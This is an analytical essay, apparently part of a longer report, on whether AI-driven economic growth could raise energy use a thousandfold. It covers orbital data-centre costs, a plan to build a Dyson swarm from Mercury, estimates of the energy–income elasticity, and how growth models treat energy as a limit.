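Forethought finds that the economics of computing in orbit depend mostly on the price of launches, now about $1,500 per kilogram. It estimates that building one gigawatt of computing and running it for five years would cost $36.8 billion with the cheapest option on Earth, a site with its own solar panels and gas turbines. In orbit, the cost would be $48.2 billion if launches cost $250 per kilogram, $35.0 billion at $100 and $30.3 billion at $50. To reach $100, SpaceX would have to fly each Starship, its largest rocket, about ten times. By early 2026, it had caught and reflown the lower stage but had never reused the upper one.

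Forethought argues that cooling in space is less of an obstacle than it first appears, because light carbon-fibre radiators could shed 175 to 360 watts per kilogram. Radiators on the International Space Station shed about 13, and NASA's ground tests suggest around 90. Nobody has flown radiators like the ones Forethought assumes. Axios' *How data centers in space could become a reality* (2026) reports that Ariel Ekblaw, whose company Rendezvous Robotics builds structures for space, told an audience it is really hard to get the heat off the servers.

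Repairs may be a bigger problem. Technicians can replace a failed chip on Earth but not in orbit, and Forethought assumes that failures would eliminate 38% of a satellite's computing power over five years. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's version of the analysis, *Will we really put data centers in space?*, thought this was too optimistic because chips might fail more often in space than on the ground. Forethought estimates that orbit would be only 5% cheaper than Earth at a launch cost of $100 per kilogram, so a slightly higher failure rate could make orbit more expensive. The consultancy BCG estimates that an orbital data centre currently costs 2.5 to 3 times as much as one on Earth, and doubts that orbit will become competitive.

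Forethought's fast scenario has up to 100 gigawatts of computing in orbit by the end of 2030, and its slow scenario has about 4 gigawatts in 2031. Both assume no transformative AI. Even 100 gigawatts would be about 0.5% of present world energy use.

Launching enough solar panels from Earth for a thousandfold rise in energy use would mean lifting 160 to 330 billion tonnes, based on Forethought's two array designs, which weigh about 8 and 18 kilograms per kilowatt of continuous power. That would take one to two billion Starship flights carrying 150 tonnes each, and American regulators now allow 145 flights a year. At $50 per kilogram, launching the lighter design would cost about 70 years of world economic output. Energy would be less of a problem, since the arrays would return the energy in the rockets' fuel in about a month. Most plans on this scale use material already in space because it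 is so difficult to lift this much mass out of the Earth's gravity.

### Taking Mercury apart

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute worked out a plan to build a Dyson swarm of solar collectors from the planet Mercury. They wanted to know how easily an advanced civilisation could send probes to other galaxies, and the swarm would supply the large amount of energy needed to launch them.

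The collectors would be thin mirrors that focus sunlight onto engines or solar cells. Half of Mercury's mass, spread around the Sun at Mercury's distance, would provide 3.92 kilograms per square metre, enough for a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. Armstrong and Sandberg think a film of a thousandth of a millimetre on a light frame would do. Their timetable rests on five assumptions:

1. A third of the sunlight reaching the collectors arrives at Mercury as usable power.
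2. Work begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on the surface.
3. A tenth of the power goes into throwing material off the planet, and the rest into processing it or into losses.
4. Each batch of material takes five years to become working collectors.
5. Half the planet is suitable for making them.

Every new collector sends back power to mine material for more. On these assumptions, the machines finish dismantling Mercury in 31 years and 85 days, with most of the mass leaving in the last four years. Sunlight is so strong there that a collector needs only about three days to gather the energy to launch the material for another (own calculation). The five-year processing time therefore limits how fast the work goes, as construction delays do in Binder's model.

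The last four years of this timetable look physically impossible. If only a tenth of the power goes into lifting, then lifting most of Mercury in that time takes a total average power of more than 10^23 watts. If most of the rest became heat on the planet, the surface would have to reach about 13,000 °C to radiate it away, hotter than the surface of the Sun. Armstrong and Sandberg mention the problem of cooling Mercury's core but not this one. The machines would have to do most of the processing elsewhere, waste far less energy, or take much longer.

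Humanity's energy use would rise a thousandfold long before that stage. This would require about 6 million square kilometres of collectors at Mercury's distance from the Sun. On the same assumptions, the swarm would reach that size after roughly 17 years, or in less than three if processing took six months instead of five years. At that size, the power sent back to Mercury would be small compared with the sunlight already falling on it, so overheating would not be an obstacle.

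Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* classes the plan as exploratory engineering, which means working out in detail how a technology could function under known physics. Such work can show that something is possible, but not when anyone could do it. Armstrong and Sandberg assume full automation, on the principle that machines can eventually do any task that people can. They argue that a major government could already set up a small mine on Mercury, at great expense. However, nobody has built a machine that can mine and refine metal on another planet, let alone one that can copy itself there. The amount of rock needed is less of an obstacle, since a thousandfold rise in energy use would take about 50 billion tonnes of Mercury, half of what people now extract from the Earth in a year.

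## Whether a larger economy needs more energy in proportion

Even if machines could collect a thousand times as much energy as people use today, they might not need it. Most forecasts of AI-driven growth are of economic output, so estimating energy use from them requires an assumption about how much energy a larger economy needs. Economists have measured this for economies run by people, but an economy run by machines could need much more or much less energy than those measurements suggest.

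### Energy use and income since 1971

The elasticity of energy use with respect to income is the percentage by which energy use rises when income rises by 1%. At an elasticity of 1, energy use rises in proportion to income. At 0.7, doubling income multiplies energy use by 2^0.7, or about 1.6. When the elasticity is below 1, growth reduces energy intensity, the energy used per unit of output.

The best estimates of the elasticity of energy use with respect to income are around 0.7. *Energy and Economic Growth* (Csereklyei, Rubio Varas and Stern, 2014; published in *The Energy Journal* in 2016) compared energy use and income per person in 99 countries from 1971 to 2010. It included firewood and other traditional fuels, which many earlier studies had left out. At each date checked, a country with 10% more income per person than another typically used about 7% more energy per person.

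Csereklyei and colleagues found no significant change between 1971 and 2010 in how much energy a country at a given income used. That amount would have clearly fallen if efficiency had improved everywhere regardless of income. Energy intensity fell because countries got richer, and it tended to rise slightly in countries that did not grow.

Liddle (2025) reviews more recent work in *Macro energy–GDP relationship* and puts the elasticity at 0.7 or lower, with similar values for rich and middle-income countries. Electricity in rich countries is an exception, as its elasticity has fallen over time and may now be 0.2 or less.

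Economists disagree about whether growth in rich countries still requires more energy. One study of 51 countries found an elasticity of 0.63 in developing countries and no significant link in developed ones. But when Csereklyei and colleagues applied the same method to their own larger dataset, they found elasticities of 0.48 for rich countries and 0.40 for the others. Britain kept its energy use per person flat while its income grew, going from high energy use for its income to low. Too few countries did the same to change the overall pattern.

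World energy use grew more slowly than the 0.7 figure suggests. Energy use per person rose by 0.72% a year and energy intensity fell by 1.07%, so income per person must have grown by about 1.8% a year. Energy use per person therefore rose by only 0.4% for each 1% rise in income per person. Large economies lowered the figure because many of them started out using a lot of energy for their income and then moved towards the norm, a reduction each country can make only once.

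### From output to energy

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, examined whether world output could grow by more than 30% a year by 2100. At exactly 30%, output doubles about every 2.6 years. If the elasticity is *ε* and the number of people stays constant, energy use reaches a thousand times its present level after

ln 1,000 / (*ε* × ln 1.3) years.

The table gives the results for a range of elasticities. All its entries are arithmetic.

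| Elasticity | Years to a thousandfold rise in energy use | Output by then, relative to today |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 22 | about 320 times |
| 1 | 26 | 1,000 times |
| 0.7 | 38 | about 19,000 times |
| 0.4 | 66 | about 32 million times |
| 0.2 | 132 | 10^15 times |

If the elasticity is 0.7 instead of 1, reaching a given multiple of present energy use takes 43% longer at any steady growth rate. This makes little difference on the fast view, where three years of growth would become a little over four. Erdil's later remarks about growth implied that energy use would reach a thousand times its present level between about 2069 and 2078 if it kept pace with output. An elasticity of 0.7 during the fast growth would move that range to about 2073 to 2086. Only a much lower elasticity would delay the date by many decades.

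The lower rows of the table are hard to take literally. At an elasticity of 0.4, each joule would eventually have to support about 32,000 times as much output as it does now. Forty years of data from economies that grew a few percent a year are weak evidence that this would happen.

### Where past savings came from

The savings so far have come largely from wasting less energy between the fuel and the task. In *A systematic review of the evidence on decoupling of GDP, resource use*, Haberl, Wiedenhofer and colleagues (2020) drew on 835 articles about whether economies can grow without using more resources. They found that output has often grown faster than primary energy use, but studies of useful exergy, the energy available to do work that actually reaches the task, did not find this over the long term.

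Exergy is the amount of mechanical work that energy could do. A kilowatt-hour of electricity can do one kilowatt-hour of work, but a kilowatt-hour of heat at 80 °C can do only 0.17 kilowatt-hours when the surroundings are at 20 °C. Useful exergy is what remains after losses in power plants, engines and boilers. If economic output rises in proportion to useful exergy, an economy can produce the same output with less primary energy only by cutting those losses.

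Such savings have a limit. About a third of primary energy now ends up as useful energy, so perfect conversion would roughly triple the output from each joule. Output would then be 3,000 times today's when energy use reached 1,000 times today's, which at 30% growth would take about 31 years instead of 38. The possible improvement is larger when measured by exergy, because people use fuels that burn very hot to keep rooms mildly warm, but it is still finite. So 0.7 is probably too low for the later doublings.

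Some of the savings in rich countries also came from importing goods that take a lot of energy to make. Haberl and colleagues cite a study that attributes much of the European Union's apparent progress to such imports. The world as a whole can't save energy this way because it has nowhere to import from.

The relationship between energy use and economic output might not hold if most of the economy's value came from software and scientific knowledge. Haberl and colleagues reviewed economies in which people did nearly all the thinking, and the usual energy statistics do not include the energy in those people's food.

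### Why machines might need more energy, or less

The estimate of 0.7 is for energy use per person. If a country's population doubles while everyone's income stays the same, its total energy use should double too. Energy use therefore rises in proportion to the economy when growth comes from a larger population, and more slowly when it comes from higher incomes.

AI-driven growth would resemble the first kind, because it comes from adding workers. A second million robots doing the same jobs in the same kind of factories would use about as much energy as the first million. Unless each new generation of machines was more efficient, the elasticity would be close to 1.

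The elasticity of energy use with respect to GDP could exceed 1 while industry was expanding. Haberl and colleagues list a study of 1960 to 1980 that found elasticities of 1.07 in China, 1.01 in Japan and 0.96 in South Korea, although it counted only commercial energy and so probably overstated the rise. Energy intensity also rose in England and Wales during the nineteenth century as coal-burning industry spread. However, Csereklyei and colleagues found that energy intensity generally fell faster in countries that grew faster. None of these countries grew at close to 30% a year, and an economy that did would have to devote far more of its output to machinery.

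Cheap energy would also raise the elasticity. Energy intensity rose in several oil-producing countries in Latin America and the Middle East, and Csereklyei and colleagues suggest cheap fuel as one reason. If robots made solar panels for almost nothing, people would have little reason to save power.

Replacing people with robots also raises recorded energy use because energy statistics leave out the food that powers human workers but count all the electricity that powers robots. A human body uses about 100 watts of food energy, or 0.8 TW for everyone alive, which is equal to about 4% of recorded energy use. People would probably keep eating after robots took over their work, so the robots' electricity would add to this food energy rather than replace it.

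Other changes would lower the elasticity. Burke and Csereklyei (2016) divided energy use in 132 countries among homes, farming, transport, industry and services to find how each contributes to the overall elasticity. Machines don't need homes or commutes, so the shares of these sectors would change a great deal. Cheap expert labour could also find ways to save energy that nobody now has time to look for, such as retuning every boiler and pump in a city. The largest savings would be in computing, where efficiency is still improving quickly.

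These effects would probably come at different times. Energy use might rise much more slowly than output while AI was mainly doing office work and research, then catch up once machines were building factories. A single elasticity for the whole period would hide this.

### How growth models treat physical inputs

Most models of AI-driven growth do not include energy as a separate input. Davidson observes that world output grew increasingly fast over the past 10,000 years. More output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. This loop weakened when richer families began having fewer children, and income per person in the leading countries has grown at a steady rate for about 150 years. AI could restore the loop, because its owners could spend extra output on more AI workers.

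The models Davidson discusses include a fixed supply of land, and technology can outweigh that limit if it improves fast enough. A task that is essential to the economy but that machines cannot do is a more serious obstacle, because growth then depends on how much of that task people can do.

In 2023, Erdil and Besiroglu examined the arguments for and against explosive growth from AI. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* summarises their finding that standard growth models often predict such growth by default once AI can replace people at most or all tasks. They thought strict regulation might be enough to prevent it, but considered many of the other objections weak, including claims that physical limits or some input that cannot be expanded would hold growth back.

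Even if predictions of explosive growth are correct, they are weak evidence about whether energy use will rise a thousandfold. Ten years of 30% growth would multiply output by about 14. At an elasticity of 0.7, energy use would rise only about sixfold, which the Earth could supply without great difficulty. A physical limit could therefore have little effect on a decade of explosive growth and still prevent later doublings.

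GATE, a model that Epoch AI released in 2025, adds the cost of computing. Investors pay for chips and research, more computing allows AI to do a larger share of tasks, and the additional output funds more computing. Tasks that AI cannot yet do limit the gains from automating the rest. Energy is not a separate input in this model either, so it can represent a power shortage only as a higher price for computing.

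The main exception is Binder's calculation, which includes electricity and fuel among its 398 industries. It assumes that each industry always needs the same inputs per unit of output, so a tonne of steel always takes the same amount of power. When the whole economy grows at a steady rate, every industry grows at that rate, and energy use doubles whenever output does, which is an elasticity of exactly 1. If one essential industry cannot expand, the others soon have to stop expanding too.

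Models that assume a fixed amount of energy per unit of output are too pessimistic over long periods, because engineers find substitutes. But a model that leaves out energy cannot show whether power plants would keep up with the growth it predicts.

### When one input cannot expand

How much a shortage matters depends on how easily other inputs can take its place. The production function from the discussion of Murphy's argument becomes simple when energy has a weight of 0.1 and other inputs are fairly poor substitutes for it (*r* = −1):

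1/*Y* = 0.9/*X* + 0.1/*E*

*Y* is output, *E* is energy, and *X* is everything else, such as robots, chips and factories. All three equal 1 today. The table shows what happens as *X* grows.

| Everything else | Output if energy stays fixed | Energy's share of the economy | Output if energy rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.3 times | 53% | 10 times |
| 100 times | 9.2 times | 92% | 53 times |
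| 1,000 times | 9.9 times | 99% | 92 times |

With energy fixed, output never exceeds ten times its present level, however many robots the economy has. Increasing everything else from 100 to 1,000 times its present level would raise output by only about 8%.

The ceiling depends heavily on how easily other inputs can replace energy. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is 0.5 in the example. At 0.8 the ceiling would be 10,000 times present output, and at 0.25 only about twice present output. Csereklyei and colleagues note that estimates for energy and capital (machines and buildings) lie between 0 and 1. That range indicates that energy is hard to replace, but it is too wide to establish where growth would stop.

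Historical data show no sign that energy has been the tightest limit on growth so far. In Sweden, energy's share of the combined cost of energy, capital and labour fell from about 35% in 1800 to 11% in 2009. In England and Wales, it fell from as much as 23% to 8%. If other inputs cannot easily replace energy, a falling share means that the supply of energy, adjusted for gains in efficiency, has grown faster than the supply of other inputs. A sustained rise in energy's share during an AI boom would be a warning that energy had become the bottleneck.

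The same reasoning applies to any input. In the interview with Patel, Erdil said that a 1% increase in labour raises output by about 0.6%, and a 1% increase in capital raises it by about 0.3%. If those figures held over a very large range, a thousandfold increase in capital would raise output only about eightfold, the same increase in labour would raise it about 63-fold, and increasing both that much would raise it about 500-fold. Erdil does not think the figures would hold if only one input grew, and expects that output would stop rising at some point.

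He thinks materials are easier to replace than workers. A manufacturer short of aluminium can build aircraft from a worse metal, though they will burn more fuel. An army of 100 soldiers cannot make up for its small size with better generals. Energy is somewhere in between, since better designs can save a lot of it but nothing can run without it.

### More capable software on the same electricity

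AI could become much more capable without a large rise in energy use. In a software explosion, AI systems would improve the programs that run on existing computers, and the improved systems would then do the same. An industrial explosion needs new mines, factories and power plants.

Recent progress in computing suggests how much output could grow without using more energy. Epoch AI has estimated that leading AI chips perform about 40% more calculations per joule each year, and that better algorithms halve the computation needed to train a language model to a given standard about every eight months. If both trends continued for five years, the energy needed to train a model to that standard would fall almost a thousandfold. AI companies could then train almost a thousand times as many such models with the same electricity, and energy statistics would not show the increase. In practice, they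 have used such savings to train larger models and serve more people.

So far, little of AI's progress shows up in world energy use. The IEA estimates that data centres used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, only part of it for AI. That total is 0.3% of the world's primary energy, or about 0.7% counting the fuel a typical power station would have burned to produce it. In 2025 the IEA projected that data centres would use about 945 TWh in 2030. The increase of 460 TWh over five years is about a sixth of the growth in world energy use in 2025 alone.

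Data-centre demand can still strain the local grid, because much of it is concentrated in a few places. Worldwide, the projection implies growth of about 14% a year. If that continued, data centres' electricity use would match the world's present primary energy use in about 44 years and reach a thousand times that level in about 96. For energy use to rise a thousandfold much sooner, either computing would have to grow far faster or physical industry would have to expand greatly.

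Software alone might not be able to make the economy grow explosively. Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth* argues that automating remote work probably would not do so, because most jobs involve some physical work. It finds the case for rapid growth in physical work vaguer, since forecasters tend to assume that advances in thinking will spread to it. In his podcast with Erdil, Barnett was only 70% to 80% confident that growth would exceed 30% a year even if AI could match people at everything and cost little to run. Both treat that growth rate as a milestone.

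Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that invention can get far ahead of construction. Erdil gave Patel the example of Edison, who tested many filaments before he had a practical light bulb and then found that American homes had no electricity. He had to build power plants and lines before anyone could use the bulb. If most inventions are like that, a software explosion would soon need more energy. Better algorithms depend less on new construction, because a company can install them on computers that already have power. The disagreement is therefore strongest over how much software could achieve before it needed new equipment.

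### What energy would reveal that GDP would not

A large rise in energy use would show that machines were expanding physically, even if they sold nothing. Factories that made parts only for one another would still need power, and satellites could detect their heat. A tenfold rise in GDP would not show this, because it could come from better medicine and software instead of a great many new robots. The difference matters to anyone worried about machines becoming physically powerful.

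GDP would better measure what people gained from the energy. Besiroglu told Patel that talking about an "intelligence explosion" is like calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Physical power grew enormously, but so did cities, finance and transport, and people began to buy new kinds of products. An energy total measures the growth in power but leaves out most of these other changes. GDP includes more of them, though it undervalues things that become very cheap.

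GDP would probably also react earlier than energy use. At an elasticity of 0.7, output would have to rise by about 45% in a year for energy use to rise by 30%. In a boom that began with software, energy use could lag output by much longer.

Output and energy use are most useful as measures when considered together. If output rose tenfold while energy use only doubled, most of the growth would have come from software or better use of existing equipment, and energy use would still have to double about nine more times to reach a thousandfold increase. If energy use rose tenfold while measured output only doubled, either statisticians would be failing to count a large machine economy or much of the energy would be wasted.
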